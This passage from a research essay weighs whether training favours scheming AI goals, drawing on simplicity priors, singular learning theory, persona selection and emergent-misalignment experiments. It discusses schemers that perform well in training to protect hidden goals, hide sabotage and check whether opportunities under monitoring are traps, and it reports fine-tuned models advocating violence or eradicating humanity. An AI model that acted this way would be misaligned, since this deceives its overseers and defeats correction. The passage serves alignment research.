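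Statisticians penalise complexity because a curve with many adjustable numbers will fit the noise in the data as well as the pattern, but they disagree about how large the penalty should be. For 1,000 data points, the Bayesian information criterion penalises each extra parameter about 3.5 times as heavily as the Akaike criterion does. Some philosophers think this is because the Bayesian criterion aims at probable truth and the Akaike criterion at accurate prediction. Either can stop an investigator from overfitting an agent's recorded choices, but they limit the complexity of the investigator's model and don't imply that the agent's goal has a short description.

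The most ambitious defence comes from Solomonoff's theory. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his prior solves the problem of choosing prior probabilities, since its predictions converge to the truth in any environment that a computer could simulate. Sterkenburg replies that any prior converges in this way if it gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis, so the result doesn't depend on favouring short programs.

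The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a preference for simplicity is reasonable only where facts about the subject support it, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's Razor* takes the same position. This view suits trained agents best, where the supporting fact would have to be that training tends to produce goals with short descriptions.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) presents evidence that neural networks favour simple functions, but Carlsmith sees a difficulty in extending this to goals. A bias towards simplicity may help networks because patterns in the world are often simple. Unless some form of moral realism is true, the world contains no correct goal for a network to discover, so this explanation applies less readily to what an agent wants. He finds it more convincing that simplicity helps because a network that uses fewer parameters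 for one job has more left for others and can therefore earn more reward.

### Goals and ways of planning

An agent's behaviour depends on both what it wants and how well it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether a preference for short descriptions could separate the two. They focused on inferring human preferences, but their mathematics applies to any agent.

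They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and the *planner* p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns π.

The hope is that simplicity will rule out such contrived pairs. To see why it doesn't, take the robot's complete policy, mistakes included, and define

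R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

R_π can be paired with a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If the robot turns left at a junction, R_π gives 1 for turning left and 0 for anything else, so the greedy planner turns left. If the robot then drives into a shelf, R_π gives 1 for that, and the planner does it too. On this description, the robot is perfectly rational and its goal is to do exactly what it does.

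The contrived pair also has a short description. It can be built from the shortest program that specifies any compatible pair, by adding a few fixed instructions that apply the program's planner to its reward function to get π, turn π into R_π, and add the greedy planner. If these instructions take c bits, the contrived pair's description is at most c bits longer than the shortest description of any compatible pair, however complicated the robot is.

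A similar trick reverses the goal. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A robot that wants the vaccine kept cold and plans well behaves identically to one that wants it to spoil and always chooses the worst way to achieve that. The second description is only two minus signs longer, but a more capable assistant built to serve the goal it gives would ruin the vaccine.

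Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these pairs are nearly as short as any. They also argue that the sensible description of a human is considerably longer, but call this a conjecture. They reason that human biases take a lot of information to specify, that people disagree about what counts as a bias, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating biases from desires.

The argument leaves open the possibility that the sensible pair is itself the shortest, however complicated it is. The contrived pairs would then be c bits longer, and if c were 10, the prior would favour the sensible pair over each of them by 1,024 to 1. A parallel with physics makes this more plausible, since physicists still seem to find simplicity useful even though any theory made up of laws and starting conditions can be replaced by a single "law" that lists everything that happens. But the proofs don't show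 that the sensible pair is the shortest, and an advantage of a few bits depends on the language.

Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem, because the planner that ignores its input runs about as fast as the policy does. Looking inside the agent can help, but only if the investigator knows what the variables in its algorithm stand for. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet either to win money or to flatter her opponent by losing to him. If her algorithm calls because it calculates from the cards that she will probably win, she wants the money. If it calls because it calculates from his confident manner that she will probably lose, she wants to flatter him.

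Otherwise, the investigator has to assume something about how the agent plans. The robot's first test already relied on the assumption that a robot with the intended goal would leave its box by the entrance 20% of the time. Under the "as if" sense of having a goal, rough competence is a natural assumption, and it rules out the hypothesis that the robot is trying to spoil vaccine but reliably failing. It doesn't settle how many mistakes to allow before concluding that the agent wants something else. The investigator needs separate evidence for that number, for example from tests where all the candidate goals recommend the same action, so that any failure must be a mistake.

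### Do schemers have simpler goals?

Hubinger's count of programs assumed that the programs for schemers and for agents with the intended goal differ in length only because their goals do. Hubinger's reason, given in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, is that any agent that performs well on demanding tasks needs much the same world model and planning procedure. An agent with the intended goal has to specify everything the developers want, which may be complicated, but a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, such as making more paperclips, and work out the rest from its world model.

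Carlsmith considers two measures of simplicity. One is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python, which again raises the problem of choosing a language. The other is the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He prefers the second because parameters are a resource that training actually has to allocate, although he leaves open how to count them. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but it doesn't describe a simpler person. Likewise, a high probability for schemers as a class wouldn't make any individual schemer's algorithm short.

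The advantage also depends on what the developers want. "Get gold coins in this episode" may take no longer to describe than a schemer's goal. But even if the intended goal is as complicated as being helpful, harmless and honest, Carlsmith thinks a schemer's goal would be only slightly shorter to describe.

His first estimate is of how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept from scratch. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the model.

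Even this is far too high, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, since it has to know what its developers want in order to give it to them. Once the concept is in its model of the world, a goal can be a *pointer* to it, which amounts to the instruction "pursue that". Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but for someone who has both concepts, pursuing it doesn't obviously take more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

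Pointers could still differ in length. If a network stored its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first, pleasure might be number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355. The first number takes 4 bits to write and the second takes 17. Carlsmith doubts that networks work like this, but he thinks a version of the argument still applies. Some concepts may be easier to turn into goals, and because so many goals can motivate scheming, training has more chances to find an easy one.

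To put an upper bound on this advantage, he supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion. Labels of 50 bits are enough to tell them all apart. If the average pointer is no longer than that, and each bit takes one parameter, then a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

How much a 50-bit saving matters depends on how strongly training favors goals with shorter descriptions. Under the prior 2^(−K), it would make the schemer's goal about 10^15 times as likely, but Carlsmith doesn't assume that gradient descent follows this rule. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other work, the advantage is tiny. If reward rises in proportion to free capacity, for example, the gap in fit is 50 divided by a trillion. With the selection strength of 200 used earlier to compare goals by fit, the schemer's odds would improve by about one part in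 100 million. Hubinger also says it is unclear whether developers would need 10 bits of extra pressure against scheming or 10,000.

A strong preference for short goals would also imply, oddly, that if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the shortest long-term goal, training should produce agents that want hydrogen, even if every task was about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and the agents in the coin and maze experiments did learn goals connected to their training. One could reply that training makes the concepts it uses easier to turn into goals, but these would include the intended goal and reward, which are among the concepts it uses most.

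If training put strong pressure on goals to be simple, it would keep replacing a schemer's goal with simpler ones. That would add to the doubt about whether a schemer can protect its goal by performing well.

### The goal alone and the whole agent

Hubinger's comparison covers only the length of the goal, but training shapes the whole network. If W is the model of the world, O is the planning procedure and G is the goal, the total length is roughly

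K(agent) ≈ K(W) + K(O given W) + K(G given W and O).

The last term decides between two goals only if the first two terms are the same for both. Suppose "keep the vaccine effective" takes 10 bits to specify and "go to the nearest bay" takes 16. To pursue the first, the robot also needs 400 bits of knowledge about how heat damages vaccine, while the second needs only 100 bits for measuring distance. The totals are 410 and 116, so the agent with the shorter goal has a much longer total description. If the robot has already learned about both heat damage and distance from its other tasks, only the 10 and 16 bits for the goals differ. Before weighting a goal by its length, an investigator therefore has to ask what else the agent had to learn to pursue it.

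Schemers need some reasoning that other agents may not, such as why good performance now serves their long-term goal and when to stop cooperating. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that this reasoning takes extra computation each time the agent runs but doesn't lengthen the agent's description, because the agent can work it out from its model of the world. Carlsmith thinks it might take extra parameters too. If the schemer's simpler goal needs at most 50 fewer parameters, 51 parameters of extra machinery would make the schemer the more complex agent.

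## What gradient descent itself favours

Whether training favours simple goals depends partly on how many of a network's parameter settings compute each function. Hubinger used random bit strings as a stand-in for that count, but researchers can estimate it for small networks by sampling. The sampling results are good evidence that common kinds of network favour simple functions, but it is less clear how far this applies to goals.

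### Many settings for one function

The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function. If someone draws the parameters θ at random, each function f has the probability

P(f) = Pr(a network with parameters θ computes f).

A puzzle in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) illustrates why some functions get a larger share than others. Your mood depends on Alice's and Bob's through one of 16 rules, such as "happy only if both are happy" or "copy Bob". Alice's and Bob's moods each depend on Carol's and Dan's through one of the same 16 rules. There are 16^3 = 4,096 ways to choose the three rules, but only 16 ways your mood can depend on Carol's and Dan's. Of the 4,096 choices, 680 (about 17%) make you always happy, 216 (about 5%) make you happy if either Carol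 or Dan is happy, and 168 (about 4%) make you copy Carol.

Constant moods are common because each layer can lose information but can't recover it. If Alice's mood is the same on two days, and so is Bob's, then yours must be too, even if Carol's and Dan's moods change. Each extra layer of friends is another chance for different situations to lead to the same mood.

Fink proves an exact result for machines of this kind with k inputs and any number of layers. As the machine gets deeper, the probability of each function other than the two constant ones comes close to 2^(−I), where

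I = log₂(2^k + 1) + log₂ C(2^k, w).

Here w is the number of 1s in the function's table of answers, and C(2^k, w) is the number of tables with that many 1s. With three inputs, "true only if all three are true" takes 6.2 bits. Depth also matters. Fink (2026), in *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine*, puts the critical depth at about 2^k layers, beyond which "always true" and "always false" dominate all other functions.

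In this proof, simplicity depends only on the number of 1s. "Copy Carol" and "happy if Carol and Dan differ" are equally probable, although most people would call the first simpler. The machine's rules are also random rather than trained, and Fink conjectures that the result extends to learning systems.

### Random draws and trained networks

For neural networks, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, rely on a bound from algorithmic information theory:

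P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

K̃(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, such as the compressed size of its list of outputs. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound holds only if the map is simple to describe and many settings produce the same function. If a = 1, twenty extra bits of estimated complexity lower the upper bound on a function's probability by a factor of about a million.

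A ceiling prevents complex functions from being probable, but simple ones can still be improbable. It also doesn't prove that a given network has any bias. It implies only that if some functions are far more probable than others, the probable ones are simple.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 possible functions. They sampled up to 10 billion random parameter settings, and every function that came up often was simple. A curve fitted to the results implied that the functions' probabilities ranged over about 39 orders of magnitude.

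Training might still favour different functions from a random draw. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of each network from different random starts, stopped each copy when it classified every training example correctly, and recorded its answers on test examples. They also estimated how often random settings that fit the training examples would give the same answers. The two sets of frequencies agreed closely for several network designs, on images, film reviews and other data. Changing the optimiser or the number of examples per step made small but measurable differences.

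To a first approximation, gradient descent behaved as if it drew parameter settings at random and kept one that fitted the training data. Most of the preference for simple functions therefore came from the map from parameters to functions, and so from the network's design. The experiments used two-class problems and networks quick enough to train thousands of times, and the random-draw frequencies were estimated from the theory of very wide networks.

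Even if training strongly prefers simple functions, complex ones can be more probable in total because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose the functions in one class take 20 more bits than those in another, so there are about 2^20 times as many of them. If each complex function is 2^20 times less probable than each simple one, the two classes are equally probable. If each is only 2^15 times less probable, the complex class is 32 times as probable as the simple one. Schemers together outweighed the intended goal in Hubinger's count in much the same way.

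In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) produced both cases in one network by changing the scale of its random weights. Its *activation function*, the rule each unit applies to its incoming signal, was the S-shaped tanh. At a small weight scale, the bias towards simple functions roughly cancelled the growth in the number of functions with complexity. At eight times that scale, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they had most of the probability. After training on half of the 128 inputs, the networks with the larger scale made many more mistakes on the other half than those with the smaller scale when the correct function was simple.

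### A preference that depends on the network's design

The weight scale made little difference to ReLU networks. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which other parts of a network's design matter in *Neural Redshift*. They gave networks random parameters and measured how complex the resulting functions were, for example by how rapidly the output rose and fell as the input changed.

ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, greater depth and larger weights made the functions much more complex. Width had no effect on complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer, made the functions simpler. Multiplying internal signals together, as language models do in their attention layers, made the functions more complex.

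The researchers also built a network with no preference among frequencies, whose random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network was practically useless on new inputs, so gradient descent evidently didn't supply the missing preference for simplicity.

A network's design can determine which of two features it uses. In one experiment, each picture showed a digit beside a coloured band, and both indicated the right answer. Networks strongly biased towards simple functions relied on the colour. As the researchers shifted the bias towards complexity, accuracy on the digit rose, then fell when they shifted it too far.

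Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an optimisation procedure to find new activation functions. They trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, both of which indicated the answer. A ReLU network relied on the digit and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Changing only the activation function made the network rely more on the photograph, but with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digit.

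Some parts of a language model favour simple outputs, while others favour complex ones. When Teney and colleagues generated text from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, the standard design produced fairly simple, repetitive sequences, while versions with tanh or sine units produced more complex ones. An investigator therefore can't reuse a simplicity prior measured on one design for another without adjusting it, even if both agents had the same rewards and training data.

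### When a simpler but worse solution wins

The sampling experiments compared functions that fit the training data perfectly. *Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, also covers the case where a simple solution fits slightly worse than a complex one.

Its main quantity is the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which describes the region of parameter settings around a solution whose training error is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Making ε ten times smaller leaves 1/100 of the volume if λ = 2, but only 1/100,000 if λ = 5. A solution with a low λ works even when its parameters are imprecise, and it counts as simple in the theory.

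Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the theory to a simple unintended solution u and a complex intended solution v. For a learner that updates by Bayes' rule on n examples, the odds between the regions around them are roughly

log [P(u) / P(v)] ≈ n[ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)] + [λ(v) − λ(u)] log n,

where ℓ is the average error per example. Suppose v's error is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 10. After 1,000 examples, the first term is −10 and the second is about +69, so the learner strongly prefers the unintended solution. After 20,000 examples, the terms are −200 and +99, and it strongly prefers the intended one. The preference changes at about 9,100 examples. Even training data that specify the intended behaviour perfectly can therefore produce something simpler if there are too few of them.

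If both solutions fit equally well, the first term disappears and the simpler one's advantage keeps growing with n. This is consistent with the earlier result that ten thousand deliveries leave the odds between the warehouse robot's two goals unchanged, because that result compared two exact goals. The deliveries also rule out parameter settings that make the robot pursue either goal slightly wrongly, and they rule out a larger share of the settings near the solution with the higher λ.

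*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing error with regret. The paper tests this on an agent looking for cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then went reliably to the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose.

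This result comes closest to ranking goals, because the middle stage looks like pursuit of a proxy. It suggests giving simple proxies more weight when training was short and less when it was long, provided that pursuing the proxy reduced the agent's reward. The evidence comes from one small environment.

The theory also bears on the choice of language for description lengths. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) defines a code in which a solution gets a shorter description if it takes up more of the network's parameter space, and proves that λ determines the main part of that description's length. In language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, a higher estimated λ was associated with less compressibility. The network's design, rather than the investigator, determines this code. But counting the words in an English description of a goal doesn't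 give the goal's length in this code.

All these theorems are about Bayesian learners, and gradient descent does not necessarily behave like one. The experiments suggest that it often passes through solutions in a similar order, from simple to complex.

### Favoured for reward or in its own right

A preference for simplicity can enter a forecast in two ways, which Carlsmith calls the "contributors to reward" frame and the "extra criteria" frame. Suppose a schemer's goal takes fewer parameters to store than the intended goal. If simplicity matters only as a contributor to reward, the saving helps the schemer to the extent that it can use the spare parameters to earn more reward. If simplicity is an extra criterion, training favours the schemer even when both agents earn the same reward. The 50-bit saving considered earlier could therefore be worth a factor of 10^15 or almost nothing, depending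 on the frame.

Hubinger told Carlsmith that the two frames are equivalent views of one question if the constants are right. Carlsmith replied with the example of a buyer who searches hard for the cheapest house but also has some poorly understood tastes. Carlsmith would predict the buyer's choice mainly from the prices.

The sampling experiments support treating simplicity as an extra criterion, at least for functions. All the functions they compared had perfect training scores, so the simple ones can't have been favoured for scoring better. The house analogy is more useful when candidate goals differ clearly in fit. In either case, an investigator who has already counted the extra reward a simple goal earned shouldn't also count the saving that produced it.

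Speed could also matter in either of these ways. Scheming requires extra reasoning, which takes computation, and more if the schemer also has to hide sabotage. Carlsmith estimates the computation needed for just one part of this reasoning, working out that good performance serves the schemer's goal. He considers a network that performs about 10,000 operations in sequence on each input. If the reasoning takes ten of them, it uses 0.1% of the computation. By his earlier estimate, the schemer's simpler goal saves at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. He concludes that the slowdown probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

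The two percentages measure different resources, and neither translates directly into reward. If reward did change in proportion to them, then at the selection strength of 200 used earlier, the extra reasoning would reduce the schemer's odds by a factor of about 1.2, and the simpler goal would improve them by 0.02%. Carlsmith accepts that both effects could be too small to matter compared with accidents such as when developers stop training.

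The penalty could also be smaller than 0.1%. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work, or store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. A model that writes out thousands of words of reasoning performs far more operations in sequence, so an extra ten matter less. Close monitoring increases the penalty, because the schemer has to check much more carefully whether an opportunity is a trap.

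The sampling experiments give no reason to treat speed as an extra criterion. A network with a fixed number of layers takes the same time to run whichever function it computes. The speed argument against schemers is therefore about reward, and it is strongest when developers limit how long a model may think.

### Whether the path matters

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger distinguishes between low and high *path dependence* in training. With low path dependence, similar training runs end in essentially the same solution, regardless of what the network learned early on. An investigator can then compare finished agents by their fit, simplicity and speed. With high path dependence, runs can end in very different solutions, so the investigator has to work out what the network probably learned first.

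Whether an agent becomes a schemer would depend largely on whether it understands its training before its goal has settled. If it still has a proxy goal when it realises that performing well would protect that goal, it may perform well for that reason, leaving training little to correct. If it has already acquired the intended goal, the same understanding gives it no reason to scheme.

The agreement between trained networks and random draws is evidence for low path dependence, because researchers could predict how often each function would appear without following the training. Similarly, when Teney and colleagues started a simplicity-favouring network from a complex function, gradient descent didn't preserve the complexity. But Mingard and colleagues' networks ended up with many different functions, so these results support estimates of how often training produces each function better than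 they support forecasts about a single agent.

Reinforcement learning probably depends more on the path training takes. A classifier receives the same examples whatever it has learned, but an agent's behaviour affects what it experiences next. A robot that settles early on the nearest bay may never try the others. Elliott and colleagues' theory covers data gathered by earlier versions of the agent, but only if those versions had some chance of doing everything the policy under consideration might do. The order effects measured in maze agents also show that training history can matter after the reward has changed.

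An investigator with enough compute for several small training runs should vary the random seed and the order of tasks across them. If the agents' choices hardly change in situations where the possible goals would lead to different actions, a prior based on finished agents is reasonable.

### From functions to goals

Nearly all these results concern functions from inputs to outputs, and several things must hold before they can rank goals. The inputs have to include distinguishing situations. The investigator also has to add up all the policies that would count as pursuing each goal:

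P(G) = the sum of P(f) over every policy f that pursues G.

Suppose 1,000 policies pursue the cold bay with slightly different routes and mistakes, and each has a probability of 2^(−30). A single policy pursues the nearest bay, with a probability of 2^(−22). That policy is 256 times as probable as any one of the cold-bay policies, but together they have a probability of about 2^(−20), so the agent's goal is still about four times as likely to be the cold bay as the nearest bay.

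A short goal such as "keep the vaccine effective" can require a complicated policy, while "always turn left" gives a simple list of actions, whether or not it counts as a goal. The experiments measured the complexity of outputs. They therefore support a preference for short goal descriptions only if agents with such goals also have policies that take up a large share of parameter space, which nobody has shown for large agents.

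The starting point also matters. P(f) assumes random parameters, but a language model begins reinforcement learning with parameters already shaped by pretraining. A function that is rare among random networks may need a much smaller change to those pretrained parameters than a simpler function would.

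## What pretraining makes likely in a language model

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of books, websites, code and conversations. In *post-training*, developers then train it to answer users' requests, by giving it example answers to imitate or by reinforcement learning.

Predicting text well requires the network to model people's goals. To continue a story about a man who betrays a colleague for a promotion, for example, the network has to keep track of what he wants. A *persona* is a character that a language model has learned to simulate from its training text, such as a real person, a fictional villain or an earlier AI system. By the end of pretraining, the network can simulate personas with many different goals, and some of them take much less further training to bring out than others.

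### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe post-training as selecting and refining one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. To forecast the effect of training a model to give response y to prompt x, they ask what sort of character would respond that way. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule applied to characters c:

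P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c).

Suppose developers train a model on code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of adding the flaw | Weight after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious expert | 95% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Careless programmer | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 50% | 50% |

The weight of a goal is then a sum over characters:

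P(G) = the sum of P(c) × P(G | c) over every character c.

If the malicious programmer is the only one who wants to harm people, the weight on that goal rises from 1% to 50%, although the training example contained nothing about harming anyone.

Other traits spread in the same way. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the 19th century. Training on plain statements can also change how the Assistant behaves. Another model, trained on paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of this.

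These results were known before Marks and colleagues named their model, so they support it less strongly than a successful forecast would. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues that bears more directly on pretraining. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

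Fiction may also give some odd goals more weight than their fit or description length would suggest. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. But the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal in the opening words, so the answer doesn't show that the model had one.

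### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

The best-known evidence for this way of thinking is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to insert security vulnerabilities into code without telling the user, then tested it on varied questions unrelated to coding. Its harmful answers included suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating eradicating humanity.

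How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets. On eight questions from the original study, models trained on incorrect financial advice gave misaligned answers 18% of the time on average, while models trained on insecure code almost never did.

They also built a broader test of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and excessive flattery. They left out items from the same subject area as the training data and measured each behaviour's change as a share of the room it had to get worse:

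Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a Δ of 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused most of the effect.

The rates at both extremes are somewhat uncertain. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of capability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method may have modified too little of it to have much effect. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once. Even so, the range is too wide for an investigator to use one model's rate as the prior for another.

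The persona selection model predicts the direction of these changes better than their size. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. If the careless programmer in the table had started at 20% instead of 4%, with the difference taken from the expert, the malicious programmer would have ended at about 19%. That is still a large rise from 1%, but the model would usually be well-meaning. Someone who chooses the starting weights after seeing the result can explain either outcome.

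The weights also move more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. In the original example, a second piece of flawed code would raise the weight on the malicious programmer to 86%, and thousands more would make that character practically certain. But real models trained on thousands of bad answers usually still answer most unrelated questions acceptably. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict view that fine-tuning is simply Bayesian conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence.

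The same kind of updating may occur while a model reads a single prompt. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) discusses an experiment with text written in the voice of another character. A model with an ordinary prompt gave the opening words much lower probability than one whose prompt matched the character, but the difference shrank over the next several dozen words or word pieces. The paper suggests that the model was shifting weight from the Assistant to the other character. This interpretation is speculative, and the experiment involved no training.

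### Inoculation prompting

If a training example affects a model through what it implies about a character, changing the request should change the example's effect. Inoculation prompting, the remedy for faulty tests described earlier, changes the request so that it asks for the unwanted response. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same insecure code doesn't make a model broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

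Bayes' rule gives the same result. If a user asks for insecure code to use in a security class, the expert, the careless programmer and the malicious programmer might each provide it 90% of the time. Because these probabilities are equal, the example leaves their weights at 95%, 4% and 1%.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) develops the idea by studying how the spread of a behaviour depends on how the persona brought out by the training context compares with the model's default persona. It cites cases where a behaviour learned in one context spread to many others, and cases where describing an unwanted trait in the training prompt made the trait appear less elsewhere.

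An investigator therefore has to read the training prompts as well as the rewarded responses. Two models with identical responses and rewards may need different prior weights if the prompts asked only one of them for those responses. Standard tests can also miss misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that some remedies for emergent misalignment leave it hidden until a particular context triggers it.

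### Why the broad solution is easier to find

A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice about money and behave well otherwise, or it could become harmful in general. Both solutions fit the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues had earlier found the general solution much easier to reach, based on measures of efficiency and stability. One plausible reason is that the narrow solution needs a rule about when to misbehave, while the general one can use a character that the network has already learned.

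Zhang and colleagues looked for an easy way to reach the narrow solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave meaningfully better behaviour on unrelated questions while fitting the training data equally well.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between behaviour inside and outside the training subject. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. The two rates approximately followed

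Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve: 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With a slope β of 0.5, training that raises the inside rate from 50% to 84% might raise the outside rate from 16% to 31%.

For each pair of subjects, different models and training settings fell close to the same line. Common methods of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, mostly moved a model along the line, so they reduced the spread of unsafe advice by making the model learn less of it. For models left out of the calculation, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery.

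Training only part of the network changed the slope. For medical advice and home repairs, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Flattery spread almost completely in both cases. The broad solution is thus a strong default under ordinary training, but its strength depends on the behaviour and on which parameters can change.

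### A change of character or a spread from nearby prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the persona account most directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any harmful training, they recorded a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They then measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training data. After training, prompts closer to that average tended to produce more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, so single answers are harder to predict than this figure suggests.

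Zhang and colleagues also predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before the harmful training. Their predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions, whether the activations came from the model after pretraining alone or after it had also been trained to follow instructions. What a network learned in pretraining therefore helps predict which of its answers will later be misaligned. The harmful training data could still explain much of the remaining variation.

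Li and colleagues argue that a model with a general evil character should misbehave at any distance from its training data. They compared trained models with untrained ones that had been told to act evil. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 for the trained models and −0.08 for the instructed ones, but the instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In the model with −0.66, the instruction produced almost the same pattern as training.

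Stronger evidence against a single evil character comes from an attempt to remove it. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, and removing the direction in its activations associated with misalignment reduced this to 1.3%. But removing the corresponding direction from a copy trained on insecure code raised that copy's rate to 15.3%. If both copies had acquired the same character, either removal should have reduced misaligned answers.

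Domingues and colleagues' results also suggest that there are several kinds of bad behaviour. They compared pairs of trained models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

Characters may still have a role. Marks and colleagues cite a study that found a feature inside GPT-4o that was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the model's misaligned behaviour more common, and suppressing it made that behaviour less common. An investigator can reconcile these findings by spreading weight over several bad characters and letting the weights depend on the context. This approach is more complicated than assuming a single switch from good to evil, and it yields fewer definite predictions.

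Superficial features of the data matter more than the persona account would suggest, since somebody who gives the same bad advice in a different format is presumably the same sort of person. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer functions, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets tested.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They then trained it on safe advice, and just 40 examples seemed to restore good behaviour. The model also resisted a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the answers were of similar length, the second round made the model misbehave again. The difference in length therefore explains much of the apparent recovery,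 but not the original misalignment.

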